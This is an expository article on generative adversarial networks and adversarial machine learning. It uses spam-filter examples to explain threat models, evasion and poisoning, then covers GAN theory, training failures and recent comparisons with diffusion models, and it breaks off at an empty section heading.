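# Generative adversarial networks and the study of attacks on machine learning

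## Background: classifiers, generative models and attackers

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks, one that produces imitation data and another that estimates whether an example is real or an imitation. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the design in 2014. The two networks train against each other, and if training goes well, the first produces images, sounds or tables of figures that pass for real ones. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and of defences against them. Its opponents are people, such as spammers who word an email to get past a filter, or someone who slips false records into a company's training data. Both subjects are called "adversarial" and share much of their mathematics, and writers often treat them as one. Both also build on a few ideas from ordinary machine learning, most of which can be explained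 using a spam filter.

### Networks, losses and gradients

A spam filter takes in an email and puts out a probability that the email is spam. First, though, some software has to turn the email into numbers. The simplest way is to count how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs, which gives a list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of what engineers call features. The simplest filter multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results,

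$$s(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b,$$

and squeezes the score $s$ into the range from 0 to 1. A word like "winner" might carry a positive weight, and the surname of a colleague a negative one.

A neural network stacks many weighted sums of this kind. Each sum passes through a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and the results feed the next layer of sums. A network of any size is still a function with adjustable numbers, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines it that way. These numbers are its parameters, usually written $\theta$. Current research on spam filters uses networks of many designs. For *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) built six, from a plain layered network to one based on a pre-trained language model.

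To find good parameters one needs a measure of how bad the present ones are. This is the loss. If the filter gives an email the probability $p$ of being spam, the usual loss is $-\log p$ when the email really is spam and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is not. A spam email that gets $p = 0.9$ costs about 0.1, and one that gets $p = 0.1$ costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. (The same two logarithms make up the quantity over which a GAN's networks compete.) Training means looking for the parameters that make the average loss over $N$ labelled emails as small as possible:

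$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{loss}(\theta, x_i, y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label of email $i$.

The search relies on the gradient, a list with one slope per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes efficiently. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction opposite to its slope, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \text{loss}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats the process many times. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, practitioners usually compute each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole collection.

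Nothing in the calculus singles out the parameters, however. One can hold $\theta$ fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input $x$, which shows how the loss would change if the email were slightly different. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, write the attacker's problem as a mirror image of training:

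$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make.

For the simple filter above, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights. Suppose a spam email scores 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88, and the word "minutes" has a weight of −0.8. Adding "minutes" three more times lowers the score to −0.4 and the probability to about 0.40. If the filter blocks everything above one half, the email now gets through. Researchers described attacks like this on real filters in 2004 and 2005. A deep network has no single list of weights like this, but *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) points out that an attacker can use its gradient in the same way, because the gradient gives the direction in which the output changes fastest.

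Gradient-based attacks suit images much better than text. An attacker can change pixel values by tiny amounts but can't change a text by three tenths of a word, which may be the step the gradient indicates. Hotoğlu and colleagues note that researchers have had trouble applying these attacks to language.

### Classifiers and generative models

A classifier, such as a spam filter, takes an example and returns a label or a probability for each label. A generative model produces examples, so a generative model of spam would write new spam emails. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines deep generative models as neural networks that learn a probability distribution over complex data, such as images or text, to generate new examples resembling the dataset.

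Whether a model is generative depends on what it captures, not on how people use it. Naive Bayes, for example, is a generative model that people commonly use as a classifier to filter spam. It estimates how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and one could use those frequencies to generate emails, though very poor ones.

Real data come from a distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, and the model defines a distribution $p_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$. Training looks for the $\phi$ that minimises a discrepancy $\mathcal{D}(p_{\text{data}}, p_\phi)$, a number that is zero when the two distributions agree. Because $p_{\text{data}}$ is unknown, the program has to estimate the discrepancy from samples. The most common choice of $\mathcal{D}$ leads to maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training examples most probable.

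Probabilities must add up to one. A network can give any image a positive score, but turning scores into probabilities means dividing by the total over every possible image, which is infeasible to compute for all but very small images. Generative models differ largely in how they avoid this computation. Autoregressive models, such as the GPT language models, split the problem into a chain of small ones (predicting the next word given the words so far), each of which is easy to normalise. A GAN's generator turns random noise into a sample without ever computing how probable that sample was; Lai and colleagues call such a model implicit. The generator therefore can't be trained by maximum likelihood, and instead gets its training signal from the second network.

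In a diffusion model, a fixed procedure repeatedly adds a little random noise to a training image until only noise is left, and a network learns to remove the noise added at each step. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network step by step until a clean picture remains. Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model trains without an opposing network. Lai and colleagues show that the training problem reduces to regression, in which the network predicts a quantity and the loss measures the error. Generation takes many steps, so it is slower than with a GAN, which needs a single pass, but diffusion has become a central approach in the field.

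A generative model can also fail by copying its training data. A model that only returned its training images would match the data very well but be useless, and if the images were medical scans, it would also breach privacy. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained diffusion models on increasingly large subsets of four standard image collections and measured how close each output was to its nearest training image. Copies were common when the training set was small and became rarer as it grew, but larger networks continued to copy at larger training set sizes. Whether a model leaks its data therefore depends partly on its size relative to the dataset, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

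### Describing an attacker

Calling a spam filter "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. Security researchers therefore start from a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli provide a convenient version, and official taxonomies, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST, use much the same parts.

Attacks differ first in the attacker's goal. In an integrity violation, the attacker gets a particular wrong answer while the system otherwise works normally, as when spam gets past a filter and nobody notices a problem. An availability violation makes the system useless to the people who rely on it, for instance by causing a filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off. In a privacy violation, the attacker seeks information about the model, its users or its data. A filter trained on private mail,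 for example, could reveal some of what that mail contained. Biggio and Roli also distinguish targeted attacks, which aim at a particular user or service, from indiscriminate attacks, which can hit anyone.

Biggio and Roli break the attacker's knowledge into four items: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacher has all four. Few spammers know that much, but defenders still run white-box tests to estimate the worst case. A gray-box attacker has only partial knowledge. For example, a spammer who knows that the filter counts words, and roughly what kind of algorithm it uses, can collect emails like those it was trained on, train a substitute filter on them and work out an attack against the substitute. The attack often works on the real filter too, which is called transfer.

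A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. To attack a spam filter, for example, they might open an account with the mail provider and send test messages to it. Hotoğlu and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most realistic kind in many settings. Biggio and Roli object to the idea that such an attacker knows nothing, and they seem right. Anyone attacking a spam filter knows that it looks for spam and that wording matters, and has a fair idea of what the training emails looked like.

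The last part is capability, which depends mainly on which data the attacker can alter. An attacker who can alter only the test data, meaning the inputs to a trained model, is limited to evasion or to learning what they can from the model's answers. One who can also alter the training data can poison the model. Spam filters are exposed to poisoning because many retrain on the mail they receive. If a spammer sends messages full of ordinary words and users mark them as spam, the retrained filter will count ordinary words as signs of spam. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite work by Nelson and others, who neutralised the SpamBayes filter through its training data with little knowledge of the system and control over only part of that data.

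Attackers are also limited in the changes they can make. A spam email must still be readable and sell something, and malware must still run.

Biggio and Roli cross the goals with the capabilities to sort the main attacks known in 2017. For a spam filter the result looks like this:

| Data the attacker can alter | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data only | Evasion: reword a spam email until it gets through | – | Model inversion (reconstructing features of the training mail); model extraction (copying the filter by querying it) |
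| Training data too | Poisoning that plants a backdoor: any email with a secret phrase gets through | Poisoning that ruins the filter: legitimate mail lands in the junk folder | – |

Membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a given email was in the training data, fits in the top right cell. The grid lists no common attack in the two empty cells, but attacks of those kinds may still be possible.

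A threat model also changes how to read an accuracy figure. Hotoğlu and colleagues repeat the claim that Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure is an average over the mail that arrives, but a spammer needs only one wording that works. They also report on DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that makes small character changes to the words that matter most to a classifier. It cut accuracy on a well-known collection of Enron emails from 99% to 40%. This does not refute the Gmail figure, because an archived collection differs from a live mail service. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack, for example the number of words the spammer may change. Such a plot may show that the filter that does best on ordinary mail is the first to fail as the attack gets stronger.

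### Two meanings of "adversarial"

An attacker in a threat model is somebody outside the system who wants it to fail, whereas the opponent in a GAN is a component that the designer added to help another component learn. Goodfellow (2018) made the same distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk at the Perimeter Institute in Canada. He wrote that in some cases, such as GANs, the designer contrives a competition between two models for a useful side effect, while in others, such as spam detectors and spammers, the conflict is real.

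In practice, training a GAN differs greatly from defending against real attackers such as spammers. The designer of a GAN chooses what the opponent tries to achieve, runs both sides on the same computers and can slow one down if it gets too far ahead. Spammers choose their own aims and keep attacking after training ends. Both sides of a GAN adjust parameters, but *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes the security problem as one in which the defender searches over the model's parameters to lower its loss while the attacker searches over inputs to raise it.

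The terms for GANs and for attacks on machine learning overlap. Goodfellow's abstract puts both under "adversarial machine learning", a name that Biggio and Roli, like most security researchers, reserve for the conflict with real attackers. "Adversarial learning" works best as the general term for any learning that involves an opponent, but Hotoğlu and colleagues use it more narrowly for altering inputs to fool a model. In *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), it means using adversarial samples to make a model robust, and "generative adversarial learning" has a separate entry. The survey *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (2020) introduces adversarial machine learning through GANs but then defines the field by evasive and poisonous inputs, which a GAN does not need.

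In adversarial training, designers attack their own classifier while it is still learning and train it on the altered inputs. The opponent is part of the training process, as in a GAN, but it represents an outside attacker. Mądry and colleagues warn their students not to confuse the two methods. They compare adversarial training to data augmentation, the routine practice of training a model on modified copies of its data, except that adversarial training uses the most damaging modifications the designer can find.

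## The game between generator and discriminator

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed the GAN because most deep generative models of the time depended on probability calculations that nobody could carry out exactly. They compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition improving both until the forgeries look the same as real money. Unlike the police in this comparison, the discriminator also gives the generator information about how to correct each sample.

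### The objective and the algorithm

The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, drawn from a simple distribution $p_z$, into a sample $G(z)$. Different lists give different samples, and $p_g$ stands for the distribution of these samples. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$, real or generated, and returns an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that $x$ is real. The networks play a minimax game, written $\min_G \max_D V(D,G)$, in which the generator tries to make one quantity small and the discriminator tries to make it large:

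$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise } z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The two logarithms are those from the spam filter's loss with the sign reversed, so the discriminator is trained as an ordinary classifier, with real examples labelled 1 and generated ones labelled 0. A perfect discriminator brings $V$ up to 0, its highest possible value. A discriminator that returns one half for everything gives $V = 2\log\frac{1}{2} = -\log 4$, or about −1.39. The generator affects only the second term, and it lowers $V$ by producing samples to which the discriminator assigns a high probability of being real.

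Each round of training has three steps:

1. The program draws a batch of noise lists and a batch of real examples, runs the noise through the generator, and moves the discriminator's parameters a small step up the gradient of $V$.
2. It repeats this $k$ times with fresh batches.
3. It draws new noise and moves the generator's parameters one small step down the gradient of $V$.

Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take far too long, and with a limited dataset the discriminator would overfit, learning the particular training examples instead of what real data have in common.

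In the third step, the generator gets its corrections. *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives the generator's gradient as the product of two factors. The first is the slope of $D$ with respect to its input, which for an image gives the direction to change each pixel so that the discriminator rates the image as more likely to be real. The second is the rate at which the generated image changes with the generator's parameters. A white-box attacker uses the same slope against a spam filter, but here it serves to adjust a second network. The need for this slope also explains why a GAN can't directly generate discrete data such as text, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged in the published version of their paper, because there is no small step from one word to the next.

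The generator never receives a real example. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this might be a statistical advantage, because parts of the training data are not copied directly into the generator's parameters. But the discriminator does see the data, so the gradients it passes to the generator can still carry information about particular examples.

### What the ideal game achieves

The 2014 proof starts by holding the generator still and finding the best discriminator against it. Written as an integral over all possible samples, the value is

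$$V = \int \left[ p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D(x) + p_g(x) \log(1 - D(x)) \right] dx.$$

If $D$ can be any function at all, its value at each $x$ can be chosen separately. For positive numbers $a$ and $b$, the expression $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$ is largest where its slope $a/y - b/(1-y)$ is zero, which happens at $y = a/(a+b)$. The optimal discriminator is therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

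It follows that $D^*/(1 - D^*)$ equals $p_{\text{data}}/p_g$. A discriminator trained only to tell real samples from fake ones therefore also estimates how much too rare or too common each kind of sample is in the generator's output. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) remarks that the two networks could for this reason be called cooperative, with the discriminator as a teacher, though he adds that this view had not yet changed the mathematics.

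Putting $D^*$ back into $V$ leaves a quantity that depends on the generator alone:

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2 \cdot \text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures of discrepancy between two distributions that a generative model can minimise. To compute it, one takes the average of the two distributions, $m = (p_{\text{data}} + p_g)/2$, and measures how far each of them lies from $m$:

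$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log \tfrac{p_{\text{data}}}{m}\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_g}\!\left[\log \tfrac{p_g}{m}\right].$$

Against the optimal discriminator $D^*$, the generator's objective $C(G)$ equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's distribution. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The lowest possible value of $C(G)$ is therefore $-\log 4$, and the generator reaches it only by reproducing the data distribution exactly. At that point $D^*$ is one half everywhere.

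Suppose that a dataset contains just two pictures, a cat and a dog, in equal numbers, and that the generator produces the cat 90% of the time. The optimal discriminator gives the cat $0.5/(0.5+0.9) \approx 0.36$ and the dog $0.5/(0.5+0.1) \approx 0.83$. It rates the dog as more likely to be real because the generator makes too few dogs. The value of the game is

$$0.5\log 0.36 + 0.5 \log 0.83 + 0.9 \log 0.64 + 0.1 \log 0.17 \approx -1.18,$$

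which is about 0.20 above the minimum of −1.39. Half of that gap is the divergence, 0.10 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The largest possible divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, which occurs when the generator never produces anything from the dataset. If the generator shifts towards dogs, the divergence falls, and it reaches zero at an even split.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that $p_g$ converges to $p_{\text{data}}$ if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the program adjusts $p_g$ directly, in small enough steps in the direction that improves the criterion. As Barnett (2018) explains in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, $V$ is a linear function of $p_g$ when the discriminator is fixed. The maximum of these linear functions over all discriminators is convex, or bowl-shaped, so going downhill can't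 end in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

In practice, a program adjusts the parameters of a network rather than $p_g$ itself. The network can represent only some distributions, and $V$ loses its bowl shape as a function of those parameters. The published paper acknowledges this ("so the proofs do not apply") and defends the method by citing the good practical record of neural networks. The June 2014 preprint mentioned only that a network introduces several critical points. Two years later, Goodfellow wrote that there was no theoretical argument that GANs with deep networks should or should not converge.

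### The generator's loss in practice

The minimax objective gives the generator hardly any gradient early in training. The generated samples are still poor, so the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, which leaves $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

Like the spam filter, the discriminator computes a score and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. With respect to that score, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ has size $D$, and the slope of $\log D$ has size $1 - D$. For a generated image that gets a probability of 0.01, the slopes are 0.01 and 0.99, so using $\log D$ gives the generator a signal 99 times as strong. For an image that already passes as real, $\log D$ gives the weaker signal, but this does little harm.

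Both losses have the same fixed point, but with the second one the two players no longer compete over a single quantity. Goodfellow acknowledges in his tutorial that the only justification for the second loss is the heuristic that each player should have a strong gradient when it is losing. The Jensen–Shannon theorem applies to the game with the first loss, which practitioners mostly don't use.

Researchers have also disagreed about how good the discriminator should be. The 2014 paper advises keeping the two networks synchronized during training, and Barnett concludes from the vanishing gradient that one should avoid training the discriminator too much. Goodfellow's tutorial instead favors a strong discriminator, because only an optimal one estimates the ratio of the two distributions correctly, and it recommends fixing a vanishing gradient by changing the loss. But Goodfellow found that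 extra discriminator steps rarely brought a clear improvement, and he recommended one step for each network.

### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues trained GANs on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), the Toronto Face Database and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of objects and animals). For the digits and faces, they reported the average logarithm of the probability density at test images the networks had not seen, where higher is better. A GAN can't compute this density, so they estimated it with a method called a Parzen window. They generated many samples, placed a small bell-shaped bump of probability on each, and added up the bumps.

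| Model | MNIST | Toronto Face Database |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | **2110 ± 50** |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| GAN | **225 ± 2** | 2057 ± 26 |

The GAN ranked first on digits and second on faces, where the margins of error are wide. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the estimate behind these rankings has high variance and works badly for data with many dimensions, such as most images. They used it because they knew of nothing better. They claimed only that their samples were competitive with those of the better existing methods. To show that the generator had not memorised its training set, they printed the nearest training image beside some of the samples. These results were fairly modest, and the paper's influence came from its method, which needed only backpropagation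 to train and a single pass through the network to produce a sample.

### Two forerunners

In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed predictability minimisation, which also sets two networks against each other. One network processes data while a second tries to predict each of the first network's internal units from all the others. The first network learns to make its units unpredictable, which pushes them towards statistical independence. The 2014 preprint on generative adversarial networks does not mention this method, but the published version calls it the most relevant earlier work with competing networks.

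Goodfellow and colleagues list three differences between GANs and predictability minimisation. A GAN is trained entirely through competition, whereas predictability minimisation adds competition to encourage independence while the network learns some other task. In predictability minimisation the networks compete over how similar two numbers are, but a GAN's generator produces an entire image, which the discriminator takes as input. Finally, predictability minimisation minimises an objective function, while a GAN looks for a saddle point, which is a minimum for one player and a maximum for the other. The last difference seems the weakest, since predictability minimisation also has one network raising a quantity that another lowers, which makes it a game too.

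Noise-contrastive estimation, published by Gutmann and Hyvärinen in 2010, is mathematically closer to a GAN. It fits a model by training it to tell real data from random noise, and Goodfellow's tutorial shows that it uses the same value function as a GAN. But the useful model is inside the discriminator, and the source of noise never changes. A GAN instead uses the discriminator to train the generator, which is the useful model and keeps learning.

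When noise-contrastive estimation uses a fixed noise source, learning slows dramatically once the model has roughly learned even a few of the variables, because telling data from noise becomes easy. One can replace the noise with samples from an earlier version of the model and repeat the process, which the published paper describes as an informal competition close in spirit to a GAN. But noise-contrastive estimation also has to evaluate the probability densities of both the model and the noise, which is usually impossible for deep generative models. GANs avoid this requirement. The published paper also distinguishes GANs from adversarial examples, which some readers had confused with them.

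### Mode collapse

The 2014 paper already describes a failure called "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many values of $z$ to the same output. This is now usually called mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of similar examples in the data. According to Goodfellow's tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, many of the generated images share a colour scheme or show the same dog from different angles.

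The example of the cat and the dog shows one way this can happen. Suppose that the discriminator stays fixed at 0.36 for the cat and 0.83 for the dog while the generator trains for a long time. The generator's best response is to produce only dogs, rather than an even split, because every dog scores better than every cat. This raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.22 nats. The discriminator then adapts and gives the dog one third and the cat 1, so the generator's best response is now to produce only cats. Barnett proves more generally that if the discriminator is fixed and continuous and the space of data is closed and bounded, an optimal generator sends every $z$ to a point where the discriminator's output is highest.

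The order of minimisation and maximisation matters. The theorem concerns $\min_G \max_D V$, where the discriminator is fully optimised against each generator. Swapping the order gives $\max_D \min_G V$, where the generator is fully optimised against each discriminator and collapses. Training in small alternating steps does not clearly favour either order, and Goodfellow observes that it often behaves like the second. Metz and others demonstrated this collapse in 2016 with data arranged in several clusters on a plane. Their generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one.

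Goodfellow concludes that GANs drop modes because of the training procedure. Many people had blamed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on the theory that it favours models that cover a few modes well. He gives two reasons to doubt this. GANs that minimise other divergences, including the one behind maximum likelihood, also drop modes. Generators also often settle on fewer modes than their capacity would allow, which the divergence alone would not encourage.

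### Non-convergence

Ordinary training minimizes a fixed loss function. In a GAN, each update to one network changes the loss function for the other, and the two networks can cycle instead of converging. The simplest game in which this happens is $V = xy$, where one player adjusts $x$ to lower $V$ and the other adjusts $y$ to raise it.

This game is in effect a very small GAN. Suppose all the real data sit at the number 0, the generator always outputs the number $x$, and the discriminator gives any number $t$ the score $-yt$, with no logarithms. Training the discriminator increases the score of the real data minus the score of the generated data, which is $xy$. The equilibrium is $x = 0$, where the generator matches the data, and $y = 0$, where the discriminator gives every number the same score.

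The slope of $V$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, and the slope with respect to $y$ is $x$. If both players take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1\,x.$$

Squaring and adding shows that $x^2 + y^2$ grows by exactly 1% at each step, so the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5%. Starting from $x = 1$, $y = 0$, the pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and ends each lap 37% further away. With smaller steps, the pair still spirals outward, but more slowly. If the players take turns instead, as in the 2014 algorithm, the pair stays on a closed loop around the equilibrium and never reaches it.

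Real GANs are far more complicated, but measurements show similar swings. In *EmbeddGAN* (2026), the image quality score of DCGAN, a widely copied design from 2015, changed by up to 15 points between successive passes through a collection of celebrity photographs. The better models reached about 30 on the same scale. The scores were based on 5,000 generated images instead of the usual 50,000, which makes them less precise, though probably not by 15 points. On CIFAR-10, DCGAN was also unstable but scored better than the other models throughout, so instability does not always mean poor images.

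### Wasserstein losses and gradient penalties

The remedies mostly change what the discriminator computes or limit how steep it can become.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein GAN in 2017 to deal with uninformative gradients. In the small GAN above, the real data sit at 0 and the generated data at $x$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is $\log 2$ whether $x$ is 5 or 0.001, and it drops to zero only when $x$ is exactly 0. It therefore gives no indication of which way to move. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other. Here it equals $|x|$, which falls steadily as the generator gets closer. It can be computed as

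$$W = \max_{D \,:\, \text{slope} \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[D(x)].$$

$D$ now returns a score instead of a probability, and researchers often call it a critic. Without the limit on its slope, the critic could make the difference arbitrarily large by multiplying all its scores by a large constant.

The most popular way to enforce the limit, WGAN-GP, adds a penalty whenever the length of the critic's gradient differs from 1 at random points between real and generated examples. In the *EmbeddGAN* comparison, WGAN-GP improved steadily on the photographs that made DCGAN oscillate, although it was slow. But *Image Generation Models* points out that a Wasserstein loss can't guarantee convergence. In the small GAN, for example, the penalty still holds the critic's slope at 1 when the generator has reached $x = 0$, and this slope pushes the generator away again.

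Zero-centred penalties, by contrast, pull the slope towards zero. The penalty known as $R_1$ applies to the discriminator's gradient at real examples, and $R_2$ applies to it at generated ones:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\|\nabla_x D\|^2\right], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_g}\!\left[\|\nabla_x D\|^2\right].$$

In the small GAN, the discriminator's slope is $-y$, so either penalty subtracts $\frac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ from what the discriminator maximises. With $\gamma = 1$, its update becomes $y \leftarrow y + 0.1(x - y)$. The spiral now turns inward, and the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 4.6% per step on average.

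Gradient penalties address non-convergence but do little about mode collapse. To reduce mode collapse, *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) uses a relativistic loss that Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2018. The original GAN loss is computed on real and generated samples separately, so a generator can succeed by moving all its samples just across a single boundary, wherever that is easiest. The relativistic loss depends on $D(G(z)) - D(x)$, the difference between the discriminator's scores for a generated sample and a real one. A generated sample has to look real compared with examples from across the dataset, and Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Sun and others that this removes the local minima that correspond to dropped modes.

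They tested the combinations on Stacked MNIST, a collection of images with 1,000 modes, using a small network. With $R_1$ alone, training broke down under both the original and the relativistic loss. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ together, training was stable under both, but the network recovered 693 modes with the original loss and all 1,000 with the relativistic loss. In a comparison across published models, DCGAN recovered 99 modes and WGAN-GP recovered 959.

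Training with $R_1$ alone failed, even though Huang and colleagues had proved that the relativistic loss converges with either penalty. Their proof is local, so it applies when the networks start close to the equilibrium, and early in training they are far from it. $R_1$ limits the discriminator's slope only at real examples, so the discriminator can become extremely steep around generated ones. Huang and colleagues saw this happen when training failed.

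### GANs and diffusion models

For several years GANs were the dominant method for generating faces, translating one kind of image into another and sharpening low-resolution pictures. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) traces their best results to the StyleGAN family, which began in 2018. Diffusion models then overtook GANs in most image generation. Dhariwal and Nichol announced the change in their 2021 paper, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. Current text-to-image systems mostly use diffusion or autoregressive models.

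The usual measure of generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network, summarises each set's features by their averages and correlations, and computes the distance between the two summaries. A lower FID is better. Speed is usually measured by the number of times a network must run to make one image.

Diffusion models owe much of their success to how easily they scale. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, note that a standard diffusion model can be enlarged without changing its training settings, while GANs often diverge when enlarged the same way. Huang and colleagues add that fear of instability kept GAN researchers using old network designs, and argue that StyleGAN without its many special tricks still resembles DCGAN.

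Their own model, R3GAN, combines the relativistic loss and both penalties with a modern network. They built it in stages from StyleGAN2 and measured FID on photographs of faces at 256 × 256 pixels:

- StyleGAN2 scored 7.52 under their short training schedule.
- Removing its tricks worsened the score to 12.46.
- The new loss brought it to 11.65.
- Two rounds of changes to the network brought it to 9.95 and then 7.05.

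Most of the gain thus came from the network. Huang and colleagues say the stable loss made the new network possible. This is plausible, but the sequence does not include the new network with the old loss, so we can't tell how much of the network's gain depended on the stable loss.

After full training, R3GAN scored 2.75 on the same faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a latent diffusion model that ran its network 200 times per image. On 64 × 64 pixel versions of photographs from ImageNet, a large and varied collection, it scored 2.09, against 2.23 for EDM, a strong diffusion model that needed 79 runs per image. Its recall there, roughly the share of the real images' variety that the generated ones cover, was slightly lower, at 0.59 compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test larger ImageNet pictures or text-to-image generation, the tasks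 where diffusion models had the largest lead.

Later work has tackled larger images. Hyun, Lee and Heo built a GAN from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and found two obstacles to scaling. The generator's early layers did almost nothing, and larger models diverged. They gave the early layers their own training signal and reduced the learning rate in proportion to the network's width, after which larger models reliably did better. In *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025), Lin, Yang and colleagues attribute instability to the ordinary GAN loss, which doesn't specify which noise should produce which image. They added a term that encourages one particular pairing, and could then train a 112-layer network.

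Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, found a further problem in GANs that produce intermediate images at several resolutions. The discriminator judged each resolution separately, so the stages could produce different pictures, and later stages largely redrew what earlier ones had made. Adding a simple penalty on the difference between each intermediate image and the final one gave the best GAN score in the table below, which covers ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels.

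| Model | Type | Network runs per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 1 | 6.95 |
| GAT (Hyun and colleagues, 2025) | GAN | 1 | 2.18 |
| Adversarial flow, 112 layers (Lin and colleagues) | GAN–flow hybrid | 1 | 1.94 |
| CAT (Hyun and colleagues, 2026) | GAN | 1 | 1.56 |
| W-Flow | One-step model without a GAN | 1 | 1.29 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 500 | 2.27 |
| RAE+DiT-DH-XL | Diffusion | 500 | 1.13 |

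On this test, GANs now nearly match the leading diffusion models in quality and are far faster. But speed is no longer unique to GANs. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) introduces W-Flow, which also makes an image in one run and scores better than any GAN in the table.

Small differences in FID warrant some caution. The measure relies on a network trained to classify ImageNet, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that a GAN whose discriminator starts from such a classifier can lower its FID without producing images that look any better to people. The 2025 transformer GAN and W-Flow both use pretrained image networks during training, so they are harder to compare with models that don't.

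The newer recipe does not work for every task either. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (September 2026) reports a negative result for R3GAN adapted to filling gaps in time series. In image generation, several methods, including *ROAD* (2026), use adversarial losses to compress a slow diffusion model into a one-step generator.

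## Learned opponents beyond image generation

Most losses are formulas written by hand, and for many tasks nobody knows a good one. Suppose a network sharpens blurred scans of printed pages, and a certain pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). With squared error as the loss, a guess of $g$ has an average loss of $\frac{1}{2}g^2 + \frac{1}{2}(1-g)^2$, which is lowest at $g = 0.5$. The network therefore learns to make the pixel grey, although sharp pages contain hardly any grey. A discriminator trained on sharp pages learns to reject grey, and its gradient pushes the network towards black or white. This is an adversarial loss, a training signal from a second network trained to oppose the first. Researchers soon found uses for it that have little to do with generating images from noise.

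### Image translation

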